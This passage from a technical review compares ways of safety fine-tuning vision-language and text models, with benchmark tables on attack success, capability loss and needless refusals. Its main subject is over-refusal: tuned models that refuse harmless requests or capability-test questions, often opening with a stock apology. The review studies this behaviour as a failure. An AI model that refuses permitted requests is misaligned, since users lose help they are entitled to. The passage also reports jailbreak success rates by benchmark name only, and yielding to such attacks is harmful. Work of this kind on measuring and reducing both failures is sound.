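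The over-refusal figures are probably too favorable, because the harmless requests came from HoliSafe's own test set rather than from a test designed to expose needless refusals. The model also had an added harmful-image classifier, which may have changed how much ordinary data it needed. The rise in attack success is the more useful finding, and it fits the XSTest results above, where models trained with ordinary data also answered more harmful prompts.

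The most direct test of how much ordinary data to include is *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which fine-tuned a text-only Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its six runs used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, but varied the share of ordinary data from 10% to 60% of the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% ordinary data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The model refused every harmful test prompt when ordinary data made up 30% of the mix or less, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher shares.

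The team recommends a share of about 40%, where over-refusal was 8.8%, but the evidence for that exact figure is weak. The test used only 34 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, so the rise in over-refusal at 60% is a difference of two prompts, and the safety results above 30% differ by only one or two. Each share also had only one training run, and the runs with more general data were longer. The large drop in over-refusal, from 11 prompts at 10% to 2 at 50%, is harder to dismiss.

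An earlier mistake by the same team may be more useful to developers than the recommended share. The team had added refusal examples but left the general data at 200 examples, which cut its share from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Developers who enlarge a safety dataset should expect to add ordinary data too, although Ma and colleagues found that over-refusal still rose with a fixed one-to-one ratio.

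### Borderline harmless requests

Most ordinary data are plainly harmless, such as a request to describe a street or count the chairs in a room. A borderline request is also harmless and deserves an answer, but it touches on a sensitive subject or looks dangerous. Shayegani and colleagues tested the two kinds separately while training Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests to mark something in an image.

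Their full mixture had 120 refusals, 1,400 borderline but harmless requests with answers, and 1,548 general examples of finding objects in images. They removed one part at a time and retrained from the original model with the same settings. The table shows, as percentages, refusal rates on harmful marking requests, on harmless ones, and on MOSSBench, where the model answers in writing. It also shows accuracy on PointArena, a test of ordinary pointing.

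| Training data | Harmful marking requests refused | Harmless, direct-harm topics, refused | Harmless, social-bias topics, refused | MOSSBench refused | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 96.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 24.7 | 65.4 |
| Without borderline requests | 99.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
| Without general examples | 96.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 26.3 | 66.7 |
| Without general examples or borderline marking requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 6.7 |
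| Without any written-answer safety data | 94.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 55.0 | 68.2 |

Removing the borderline requests made the model refuse every harmless marking request about social bias, even though 93% of its training examples were still ordinary and its pointing accuracy had hardly changed. A high share of ordinary data is therefore not enough if none of it resembles the harmful requests, because the model can then fit its training data by refusing anything that sounds sensitive and answering everything else.

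Removing the general examples, by contrast, had almost no effect. The borderline marking requests gave the model practice at producing coordinates, so they maintained that skill as well as limiting over-refusal. When the team removed those requests too, pointing accuracy fell to 6.7%. The model refused every harmful request in that run, but mostly because it failed to mark anything.

The last row of the table shows that harmless examples must also match the form of the request. Without written-answer examples, MOSSBench refusals rose to 55.0%, even though 400 borderline marking requests remained in the mixture. This makes the MOSSBench result in the second row harder to interpret, because removing the borderline requests also removed all the harmless examples with written answers. The results on marking requests are better evidence for including borderline requests, because 1,548 general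 examples of that form remained.

Each version was run only once, on one model, but differences of 60 points or more are unlikely to be chance. Menezes and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. They kept the share of general data nearly constant while raising the number of helpful answers in their training data from 145 to 280, with extra weight on examples about people in crisis. Over-refusal fell from 23.5% to 11.8%, or from eight test prompts to four. Their previous version had wrongly refused requests such as how to help a friend in crisis, and general data had not corrected this.

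It is not known how many borderline requests a larger safety run would need. Shayegani and colleagues used almost 12 per refusal in the full mixture above. Another version of the model, trained with a different style of refusal, used fewer than 5 per refusal and over-refused only slightly more. Even at that lower rate, VLGuard's 2,000 refusals would require more than 9,000 borderline requests, which may be more than necessary. A more practical approach is to replace some of the usual 5,000 ordinary examples with borderline ones, then adjust the number after testing on harmless requests that look dangerous.

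Developers can create these examples without the model's original training data. Shayegani and colleagues used another model to help write harmless versions of sensitive requests. For questions that might invite a stereotype, they added a neutral fact that settles the answer. For example, they asked who in a picture was the researcher, after stating that the person on the left led a funded research project. They gave each request to the original, untuned model and kept its reply only if it answered correctly and did not refuse. The safety run therefore trains the model on its own good answers, which should avoid some of the mismatch caused by using data from other sources. Because the method keeps only requests that the original model already handles well, it can preserve that behavior but can't correct needless refusals that were there from the start.

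## Mixed or post-hoc: what the direct comparisons found

Zong and colleagues found almost no difference between mixed and post-hoc fine-tuning, but two later teams found large ones. When Lee and colleagues used VLGuard both ways, the mixed model still answered many harmful text requests, while the post-hoc model refused most harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that training examples of refusals to harmless medical questions worked well in a post-hoc run but did little when mixed into full visual instruction tuning. Differences in training data and tests explain much of the disagreement.

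### VLGuard used both ways on Llama-2-Chat

Lee and colleagues applied both procedures to Llama-2-Chat-7B, using the same filtered visual training data as in their test of safety loss. They call mixed fine-tuning "multitask learning" and post-hoc fine-tuning "sequential learning."

The table shows over-refusal rates in the last column and attack success rates in the others, all in percent. SIUO is a set of 167 cases in which the image and the text each look safe but together call for a cautious answer.

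| Model | SorryBench (text) | WildJailbreak (text) | MM-SafetyBench | SIUO | FigStep | XSTest, safe half refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, before visual training | 6.5 | 10.9 | – | – | – | 68.0 |
| Visual training only | 26.2 | 58.1 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 19.6 |
| Mixed | 15.8 | 48.6 | 0.4 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Post-hoc | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 73.2 |

On the image-based tests, attacks succeeded an average of 3.1% of the time against the mixed model and 0.7% against the post-hoc model. On the text-only tests, the averages were 44.8% and 0.7%. These averages appear to count every prompt equally, so the small SIUO test barely affects the image average, and WildJailbreak has almost nine tenths of the weight in the text average.

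Mixed and post-hoc training tie on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful request is in the picture. This supports Zong and colleagues' finding that VLGuard can stop such attacks even when it makes up only about 0.3% of a full training run.

The mixed model did much worse on text. Adding VLGuard recovered about half of the safety lost on SorryBench but only a fifth of that lost on WildJailbreak. Text-only attack success kept rising throughout the mixed run, so the refusals slowed the loss of safety but didn't stop it.

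The post-hoc model resisted nearly every attack but refused 73.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. Llama-2-Chat had refused 68.0% of them before visual training. A second experiment, with Vicuna-7B as the language model, suggests that post-hoc training doesn't simply restore the original model's caution. The next table gives average attack success, over-refusal and capability, in percent.

| Model | Text-only attacks | Image-based attacks | XSTest, safe half refused | Image understanding |
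|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, before visual training | 11.6 | – | 27.3 | – |
| Visual training only | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 | 61.1 |
| Mixed | 51.1 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 60.9 |
| Post-hoc | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |

The post-hoc version of Vicuna refused more than nine in ten harmless prompts, although the original model was not especially prone to refusing. Its 1.0% attack success rate on text is therefore weak evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that refuses this often will refuse most harmful requests anyway. Mixing the safety examples into instruction tuning had much the same effect as it did with Llama-2-Chat. It gave strong protection against image-based attacks but little against text attacks, and it barely changed over-refusal.

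### The apparent collapse in capability

Lee and colleagues also report that the post-hoc model lost about a third of its ability to understand images, and suggest that it forgot some of its visual training. The problem appears narrower in the individual scores for the Llama-2-Chat models, in percent.

| Model | MMBench | SEED-Bench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual training only | 65.3 | 67.1 | 61.2 |
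| Mixed | 66.1 | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Post-hoc | 60.1 | 64.3 | 2.0 |

The post-hoc model lost 5.2 points on MMBench and 2.8 on SEED-Bench, which are noticeable but modest drops. Nearly all of the decline in the average comes from MME. (The paper's printed averages do not quite match its individual scores, so the individual scores are the better guide.)

MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 2.0% means almost none of the replies contained an answer the scoring could accept. The model may have refused the questions or replied in full sentences where the test required one word. VLGuard's answers to harmless questions average 37 words, so training on them alone could make a model less likely to give short answers. Either fault would annoy users but should be easier to fix than a real loss of visual knowledge.

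The Vicuna version probably failed in the same way. Its average fell by 21 points, about as much as a collapse on one of the three tests would cause.

Lee and colleagues propose weight merging as an alternative to both procedures. They averaged the weights of the post-hoc model and a version trained on extra image conversations, in a ratio of 4 to 6. The merged Llama-2-Chat model kept average attack success below 1% and scored 61.6% on the capability tests, but the merged Vicuna model scored only 49.4%.

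### Refusals of harmless questions in full visual training

Wang and colleagues first trained a model on 2,000 refusals of harmless medical questions after its instruction tuning. They then repeated full visual instruction tuning from Vicuna-7B, this time mixing in refusals equal to 2% or 5% of the original data.

The next table compares the runs, with attack success rates in the last three columns. The numbers of refusals in the mixed runs are calculated from the 664,801 ordinary examples.

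| Run | Refusals | Times the model sees a refusal | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | XSTest, unsafe half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 0 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 24.5 |
| Mixed, 2% | about 13,300 | about 13,300 | 58.9 | 99.4 | 23.0 |
| Mixed, 5% | about 33,200 | about 33,200 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 27.0 |
| Post-hoc | 2,000 | 6,000 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 18.0 |

Even the 2% run used more than six times as many refusals as the post-hoc run, and its model saw a refusal more than twice as often. That model still answered about 59% of the MM-SafetyBench requests and almost every FigStep request. Raising the share to 5% brought no further improvement.

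Wang and colleagues conclude that refusals without safety content work only when they make up a large enough part of the training data, which is much easier to arrange in a short post-hoc run. But the post-hoc run also started from a finished vision-language model and used LoRA, while the mixed runs started from Vicuna and updated all the language model's weights. LoRA alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Zong and colleagues got similar results with LoRA and full fine-tuning under both procedures.

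The lack of improvement from 2% to 5% suggests another explanation. A full run trains the model on hundreds of thousands of answered questions alongside the medical refusals, so it may learn to refuse only medical questions. A short run gives it less opportunity to learn that distinction, so the refusals may spread to other unusual prompts, including attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly. It would help to check whether the mixed models refuse new medical questions but answer other unfamiliar ones.

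Their result is weak evidence against mixing in real safety examples, since VLGuard worked at a far lower share in Zong and colleagues' mixed run on the same base model. VLGuard includes actual harmful requests, so the model doesn't have to infer what to refuse from refused medical questions. However, these results come from two teams' experiments, and nobody has tested VLGuard and the medical refusals at the same share in otherwise identical full runs.

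### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the three studies, using the settings for the 7B models.

| | Zong and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | VLGuard | VLGuard | refusals of harmless medical questions |
| Ordinary data added to post-hoc run | 5,000 examples | none described | 5,000 examples |
| Passes over the data, mixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
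| Passes over the data, post-hoc | 3 | not listed separately | 3 |
| Learning rate, mixed | 2e-5 | 2e-5 | 2e-5 |
| Learning rate, post-hoc | 1e-5, or 2e-4 with LoRA | not listed separately | 2e-4 with LoRA |
| Text-only safety tests | AdvBench, XSTest | SorryBench, WildJailbreak | XSTest |
| Image-based safety tests | FigStep, VLGuard | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, SIUO | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench |
| Judge of harmful replies | phrase matching, checked with Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | phrase matching |

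Much of the over-refusal in Lee and colleagues' post-hoc models probably came from training without ordinary data. They describe a separate round of training on VLGuard and mention no other data.

Something else must have contributed, because the Vicuna version refused 92.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 58.4% for the LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues trained on VLGuard alone. The Vicuna version may have trained for longer. Lee and colleagues list one pass at a batch size of 64 for visual training and give no separate settings for the VLGuard run. At that batch size, one pass over VLGuard would take fewer than 50 weight updates. Yet they report that safety fine-tuning took about an hour on four H100 GPUs, compared with about six hours for all of visual training, which covers several hundred times as much data. The VLGuard run may therefore have made many passes, or the hour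 may include time spent on other steps.

The choice of tests is a more likely cause of the mixed models' poor text results than a lack of ordinary data or a difference in recipe. A mixed run contains plenty of ordinary data, and the two teams used nearly the same recipe, both with Vicuna-7B. Zong and colleagues measured text safety with blunt requests, the same requests with a fixed suffix, and the short questions in XSTest. VLGuard's harmful instructions are also short, averaging about 8 to 14 words. The requests in WildJailbreak are disguised, so recognizing them takes more than recalling what a typical harmful instruction looks like.

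VLGuard also pairs every instruction with an image. In a mixed run, it therefore doesn't directly train the model to refuse text-only requests, while the text-only conversations in LLaVA's data train it to answer them. This would explain why the results were strong on images and weak on text. Adding text-only refusals of disguised requests to the mix might help, but none of the three teams tried it.

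Mixed fine-tuning is not always weaker against jailbreaks. In Zong and colleagues' test with repeatedly rewritten requests, the mixed model did better than the post-hoc model, which had trained with ordinary data. Some of the advantage Lee and colleagues found for post-hoc training on text may therefore disappear once the model no longer refuses nearly everything.

The choice of judge seems to matter less for the comparison. When Zong and colleagues rescored their models with Llama Guard, the suffix attack succeeded 11.9% of the time against the mixed 7B model and 13.2% against the post-hoc one, still nearly a tie. Absolute rates are less reliable, even when teams use the same classifier. With Llama Guard 3, Ding and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded 50.0% of the time against the original LLaVA-1.5-13B, while Lee and colleagues found 97.6% against their 7B model.

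Ding and colleagues also compared mixed and post-hoc use of VLGuard, on LLaVA-1.5-13B. FigStep's success rate fell to zero under both. On MSSBench, the mixed model handled 7.0% of the unsafe cases and 97.7% of the safe cases correctly, compared with 10.0% and 95.3% for the post-hoc model. Neither procedure taught the model to handle requests whose danger depends on the situation. The small differences between the two are closer to Zong and colleagues' near-tie than to the large gaps that Lee and colleagues found.

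The most useful missing experiment would repeat Lee and colleagues' post-hoc run with 5,000 ordinary examples and test the model on WildJailbreak. If attack success stayed low while over-refusal fell, post-hoc training would have a real advantage on text. If both rates moved towards the mixed model's results, most of the apparent advantage would have come from indiscriminate refusal.

### Order of training in text-only models

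Text-only studies can vary the order of training more easily. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. They taught the two kinds of refusal one after the other, in either order, or shuffled all the data into one run. The table gives MMLU accuracy and refusal rates, in percent.

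| Model and order | MMLU | AdvBench refused | XSTest, safe half refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety last | 61.8 | 69.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety first | 46.6 | 95.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, shuffled | 55.4 | 70.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety last | 70.5 | 64.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety first | 61.5 | 94.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shuffled | 64.3 | 61.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety last | 69.6 | 72.7 | 32.4 |
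| Gemma-2-9B, safety first | 60.3 | 91.5 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, shuffled | 62.5 | 64.8 | 35.8 |

Shuffling is closest to mixed fine-tuning, and putting safety last is closest to post-hoc. The two gave similar refusal rates, but the models with safety last scored 6 to 7 points higher on MMLU. Training on safety last did not cause the over-refusal that Lee and colleagues saw, likely because the safety data came from a method designed to teach refusal without needless refusals.

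Putting the safety stage first produced the most over-refusal, probably because the final stage then taught the models to decline questions they couldn't answer. Training on that final stage alone also left all three models refusing more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts. The content of the last stage seems to strongly influence how readily a model refuses.

This experiment is only loosely comparable to vision-language training, because both of its stages taught a form of refusal, whereas visual instruction tuning mostly teaches compliance. Some of the refusal rates are also odd, such as the original Llama-3-8B refusing only 21% of AdvBench's blunt requests but every unsafe prompt in XSTest. The differences between training orders are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

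In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether early safety training survives later training on general tasks. They added a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which Qwen3 models learned safety and general reasoning together. They compared this approach with two other methods that introduce safety data early.

With the new method, attacks on the 8B model succeeded 3.4% of the time when half the examples in the later instruction tuning were safety examples, and 5.1% of the time when none were. With the two other methods, the rate rose much more, from 5.0% to 15.9% and from 4.6% to 18.0%. Early safety training can therefore survive later tuning without safety examples, but leaving them out of the final stage is risky. Visual instruction tuning of a chat model carries the same risk, and both mixed and post-hoc fine-tuning address it by including safety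 examples in the last stage.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B's base model on the same reasoning examples in two ways. The attack success rate was 22.8% when the examples were used as ordinary instruction tuning and 7.5% when they were used in the new stage. Both runs started from the same base model, and the 7.5% was measured before any later training. The gap therefore reflects differences in how the model was trained on the examples, such as counting the loss on prompts as well as answers, rather than when it saw them.

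The best time to introduce safety data may also depend on how the finished model generates text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest models under ordinary sampling, while the earliest start gave the best results with a decoding method that steers towards safe replies. This matters mainly to the few vision-language developers who pretrain their own language models.

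### Practice with newer open models

Current open models go through more training stages than LLaVA did, which makes it harder to classify their safety training as mixed or post-hoc. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering both the queries and the responses in its supervised fine-tuning data, with "ethical integrity" among the criteria. This filtering removes unsuitable material but does not add examples of refusals. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL then goes through reinforcement learning, part of which aims to match human preferences.

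If that part rewards safe refusals, Qwen3-VL learns some of its safety behavior after supervised fine-tuning, as in the post-hoc procedure. If the supervised data also contains refusals, the developers use both approaches, but the filtering and reinforcement learning don't show whether it does.

For an outside developer, post-hoc training is usually the only option with such a model, and copying a recipe designed for LLaVA can harm it. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on VLGuard for three passes at a learning rate of 1e-5, the same settings Zong and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. They say they used the VLGuard training set but don't mention the 5,000 ordinary examples, and their Instruct model became less helpful in everyday conversations.

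Shayegani and colleagues cite a more extreme result from Rong and others. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the version trained to reason before answering, refused 21.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests before VLGuard training and 95.0% afterwards. After training on Think-in-Safety, a dataset whose answers include safety reasoning, the rate was 64.0%. Training on 2,000 more refusals has less benefit and more risk for a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

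### Choosing between the procedures

A team about to run visual instruction tuning should mix in safety examples that contain real harmful requests. In these studies, this reliably helped against image-based attacks and carried a low risk of over-refusal. In Lee and colleagues' two mixed runs, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by less than 3 points. The team should then test the model on disguised text requests, where those two runs did worst.

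If the model fails that test, a short post-hoc run takes much less compute than repeating the full training run. It should include text-only safety examples as well as ordinary data. None of the three main comparisons included a post-hoc run after a mixed one, so the developer would need to compare the model before and after the extra run.

Someone starting from a finished model should use post-hoc training and always include ordinary data alongside the safety examples. The ordinary data should contain questions that call for a one-word answer, given the collapse on MME, and harmless requests that look dangerous.

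A developer whose only safety data are generic refusals, not paired with harmful requests, should also train post-hoc, because Wang and colleagues' mixed runs had little effect even with more than 33,000 such refusals. Collecting a few hundred real harmful requests would probably be a better use of effort.

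## What safety tuning costs in capability and needless refusals

Zong and colleagues say in their paper's title that safety tuning has "(almost) no cost", and their scores mostly support this for the models and tests they chose. Some later teams that used the same safety data on newer models and harder tests found very large losses. In the worst cases, much of the loss comes from models refusing questions or answering in the wrong form, so the models lost less knowledge than their scores suggest.

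### The scores behind "almost no cost"

Zong and colleagues measured capability with four tests. MMLU and AlpacaEval use only text. For AlpacaEval, ChatGPT compared each model's replies to 300 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions from school science, and VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The table gives the scores in percent. The cleaned-data rows are for the retrained models described earlier, whose training data included no safety examples.

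| Model | MMLU | AlpacaEval | ScienceQA | VizWiz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 36.5 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 37.7 | 63.0 | 68.1 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed | 37.7 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc with LoRA | 36.4 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 44.7 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
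| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 45.9 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 46.5 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 41.4 | 38.7 | 57.1 | 53.6 | 47.7 |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 41.7 | 46.5 | 59.4 | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 41.4 | 42.7 | 57.6 | 54.7 | 49.1 |

The average fell by 0.2 points for the 13B model given safety examples after instruction tuning, and rose for the others. Zong and colleagues suggest that safety data can make a model more helpful.

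The runs on cleaned data cast doubt on that suggestion. Without any safety examples, the two LLaVA models gained 1.1 and 0.9 points, most of the 1.3 and 1.2 points that the mixed models gained. Removing 0.04% of the training data probably didn't improve the models' answers about photographs. A simpler explanation is that the team downloaded the original models but trained the cleaned and mixed versions itself, and two runs of the same recipe rarely score exactly the same. The mixed models scored only 0.2 and 0.4 points higher than the cleaned ones.

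MiniGPT-v2's larger gain has no such comparison. About 70% of the mixed version's improvement comes from AlpacaEval, where scores can easily move 3 points in either direction by chance. The scores are therefore good evidence that safety tuning did little harm on these tests, but weak evidence that it helped.

Results were similar on VLGuard's own harmless questions. GPT-4V judged whether each model's answer was better than a reference answer GPT-4V had written earlier. LLaVA-1.5-7B won 18.8% of these comparisons before safety tuning, 20.8% after mixed fine-tuning and 19.0% after post-hoc fine-tuning. The win rates of the fully fine-tuned 13B model and MiniGPT-v2 changed by about half a percentage point or less.

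### Harder tests

Ding and colleagues chose tests that are harder or less familiar to the models. MMStar has 1,500 questions that a model can't answer without looking at the image. MMMU has college-level questions, some with several images, and every question in the MMT-Bench subset they used has several images. They also used MSSBench, where only the image shows whether a question is safe to answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column covers only MSSBench's harmless cases.

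| Model | MMStar | MMMU | MMT-Bench | MSSBench, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 34.1 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 99.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, mixed | 31.7 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 97.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, post-hoc | 31.1 | 33.0 | 45.0 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 58.5 | 51.0 | 62.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, post-hoc | 51.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 64.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, original | 62.9 | 54.3 | 60.7 | 99.7 |
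| InternVL2.5-8B, post-hoc | 61.7 | 52.7 | 58.7 | 63.3 |

Every tuned model's score fell most on the multi-image test. Ding and colleagues found that most of the VLGuard-trained models' failed replies began with "I'm sorry". These models were refusing test questions, so their scores understate what they could still do.

A lack of ordinary data can't explain the mixed LLaVA model's 13-point drop, because mixed training includes all of the visual instruction tuning data. But LLaVA-1.5 learned from conversations about one image at a time, so nothing in that data would stop it from refusing questions about several images. Chance may also have contributed, because the mixed model came from a separate full training run, and a skill that training never targets can vary between runs. The earlier tests used a LLaVA model retrained without VLGuard as the baseline, which would have been a better comparison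 here too.

After training on VLGuard, Qwen2-VL lost 17 points on MMT-Bench, while InternVL2.5 lost only 2. Differences in training may explain the gap. Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5 themselves at a learning rate of 5e-6, half the rate in the original post-hoc recipe for full fine-tuning, but they downloaded a Qwen2-VL model that another team had trained on VLGuard and published. The post-hoc data also lacked the usual 5,000 ordinary examples. The 17-point loss is therefore a warning about that Qwen2-VL model, but a poor estimate of how much capability models lose under the full recipe.

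InternVL2.5 is the more worrying case for a developer who relies on capability scores. Its accuracy on harmless MSSBench requests fell by 36 points, but it lost at most 2 points on each of the three capability tests, a drop that would look acceptable on its own.

The blank-picture test by Ding and colleagues, described earlier, explains some of these needless refusals. Qwen2-VL refused far more often with a white picture than with none. InternVL2.5 refused almost as often without a picture as with a white one, so the presence of an image explains little of its over-refusal. With the original MSSBench pictures, Qwen2-VL refused 32.6% of the harmless instructions and InternVL2.5 refused 42.5%. Both rates are lower than with the blank picture, perhaps because a blank picture is unlike most images the models were trained on.

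Text-only safety data had smaller side effects. The same team trained the models on 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text requests, each paired with an all-black picture. InternVL2.5 lost between 0.3 and 2.4 points on the three capability tests and still handled 99.3% of harmless MSSBench requests correctly. But the training gave little protection against FigStep attacks, which still succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% before the training and 0% after VLGuard.

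### Reasoned answers in place of stock refusals

Because so many failed replies began with an apology, Ding and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's 2,000 refusals. They used a much larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, to analyze each harmful request, explain why it was unsafe and then give a safe reply. They left the 1,000 harmless answers unchanged.

The table compares these reasoned answers with the original stock refusals, both added after instruction tuning. It also includes MIRage, the same team's two-image recipe. The capability column averages scores on MMStar, MMMU and MMT-Bench, and the last column averages scores on the harmless and dangerous halves of MSSBench. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

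| Model and safety data | Capability | MSSBench, harmless | MSSBench, dangerous | MSSBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 40.3 | 99.7 | 2.7 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, stock refusals | 36.3 | 95.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, reasoned answers | 38.5 | 97.3 | 11.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 57.5 | 99.2 | 5.0 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, stock refusals | 46.3 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
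| Qwen2-VL-7B, reasoned answers | 54.7 | 91.2 | 23.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MIRage | 57.5 | 94.3 | 33.0 | 63.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, original | 59.3 | 99.7 | 3.0 | 51.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, stock refusals | 57.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, reasoned answers | 58.2 | 88.3 | 35.4 | 61.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MIRage | 59.7 | 87.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 |

Training on reasoned answers instead of stock refusals reversed about three quarters of the capability loss in Qwen2-VL, half in LLaVA and a third in InternVL2.5, which had lost much less. It also restored most of the lost accuracy on harmless requests. The FigStep attack's success rate stayed below 1% for all three models.

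However, the reasoned versions of the two newer models also missed more of the dangerous cases. The last column helps show whether a model can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones or is just cautious. A model that refused at random would average 50%, because each extra refusal would raise its score on the dangerous half as much as it lowered its score on the harmless half. After training on stock refusals, the two newer models averaged 62% and 63%, so they could tell some dangerous cases from harmless ones, although Ding and colleagues conclude that models trained this way don't recognize harmful intent and simply refuse most images. Reasoned answers left the average unchanged for InternVL2.5 and lowered it for Qwen2-VL. On this test, the rewriting mostly made the models more willing to answer, whether or not the request was dangerous.

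MIRage did better, with the highest MSSBench average for both newer models and no loss of capability. Its two-image examples train the model to relate the parts of a request to each other. On SIUO's safe-looking image-text pairs, InternVL2.5 replied safely in 24.9% of cases before training, 64.2% after training on VLGuard answers that include reasoning, and 71.3% after MIRage. Replacing MIRage's image-based requests with text-only versions lowered the rate to 37.7%, which shows that the images contributed to the gain.

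After MIRage, average accuracy on five capability tests rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points for three other models, Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and LLaVA-OneVision. But MIRage still caused needless refusals. InternVL2.5 refused 20.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests after MIRage. That is far below the 87.3% after VLGuard alone, but 44 more requests than the original model refused.

Some of MIRage's apparent losses on harmless MSSBench cases are not refusals. In one, the picture showed a small child with a tennis racket and the user asked how to improve their grip. The model gave detailed advice and added that the child should wear protective gear. The scoring allows no warnings in replies to harmless cases, so it counted this answer as a failure, though many users would disagree.

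Reasoned answers can also take longer to generate. On harmless MSSBench requests, the average reply time rose after MIRage from 3.6 to 4.2 seconds for InternVL2.5 and from 2.4 to 2.6 seconds for Qwen2-VL. Replies to harmful two-image requests became faster because the models no longer wrote long, compliant answers.

### Why the opening words matter

VLGuard's refusals already contain explanations, so a lack of reasons can't be the only cause of needless refusals. The apology at the start seems to cause many of them. Besides removing the refusal sentence, Kim and Kim tried moving, rewording and replacing it in text-only experiments. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each change.

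| Form of the safety answers | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 39 |
| Refusal sentence in the middle | 58 |
| Refusal sentence at the end | 60 |
| Refusal sentence first, in 15 different wordings | 55 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44 |
| Explanation only | 71 |
| Explanation only, naming the requested action | 80 |

The polite opening did almost as much harm as the apology, although it doesn't refuse anything. Each is a fixed phrase that starts every safety answer. The model can learn to produce that phrase whenever an alarming word appears, regardless of what the user wants. Varying the wording of the refusal helped, but leaving it out helped more.

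Kim and Kim tested this explanation by adding the refusal sentence only to training answers for requests that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% when no training answer had a refusal sentence. When it was "steal", the share of harmless "steal" requests answered fell from 64% to 52%. Answer rates for harmless requests with the other words mostly changed less, except for those with "money", which the model refused more often whichever word Kim and Kim chose. Each percentage is based on only 50 requests, but the drops support the idea that models link refusals to individual words.

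Removing the refusal sentence made little difference to safety, even on harder harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20% of them without the sentence and 21% with it. Its average score on six capability tests was slightly lower without the sentence (53.3%) than with it (54.1%), while Mistral-7B's was slightly higher (47.7% without, 47.1% with), so the form of the answer seems to have no consistent effect on capability. The comparison doesn't include models trained without safety data, so it doesn't measure how much the safety examples themselves reduce capability.

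These models had no earlier chat training and were given no images, so the size of the effect may differ in a vision-language model. But Ding and colleagues found over-refusal that fits the same pattern when MIRage's answers began with "I'm sorry". InternVL2.5's average on five capability tests fell only slightly with that opening, from 61.3% to 59.9%. A developer who writes new safety examples should therefore start each answer with something specific to the request, and measure over-refusal separately from capability.

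### Models that reason before answering

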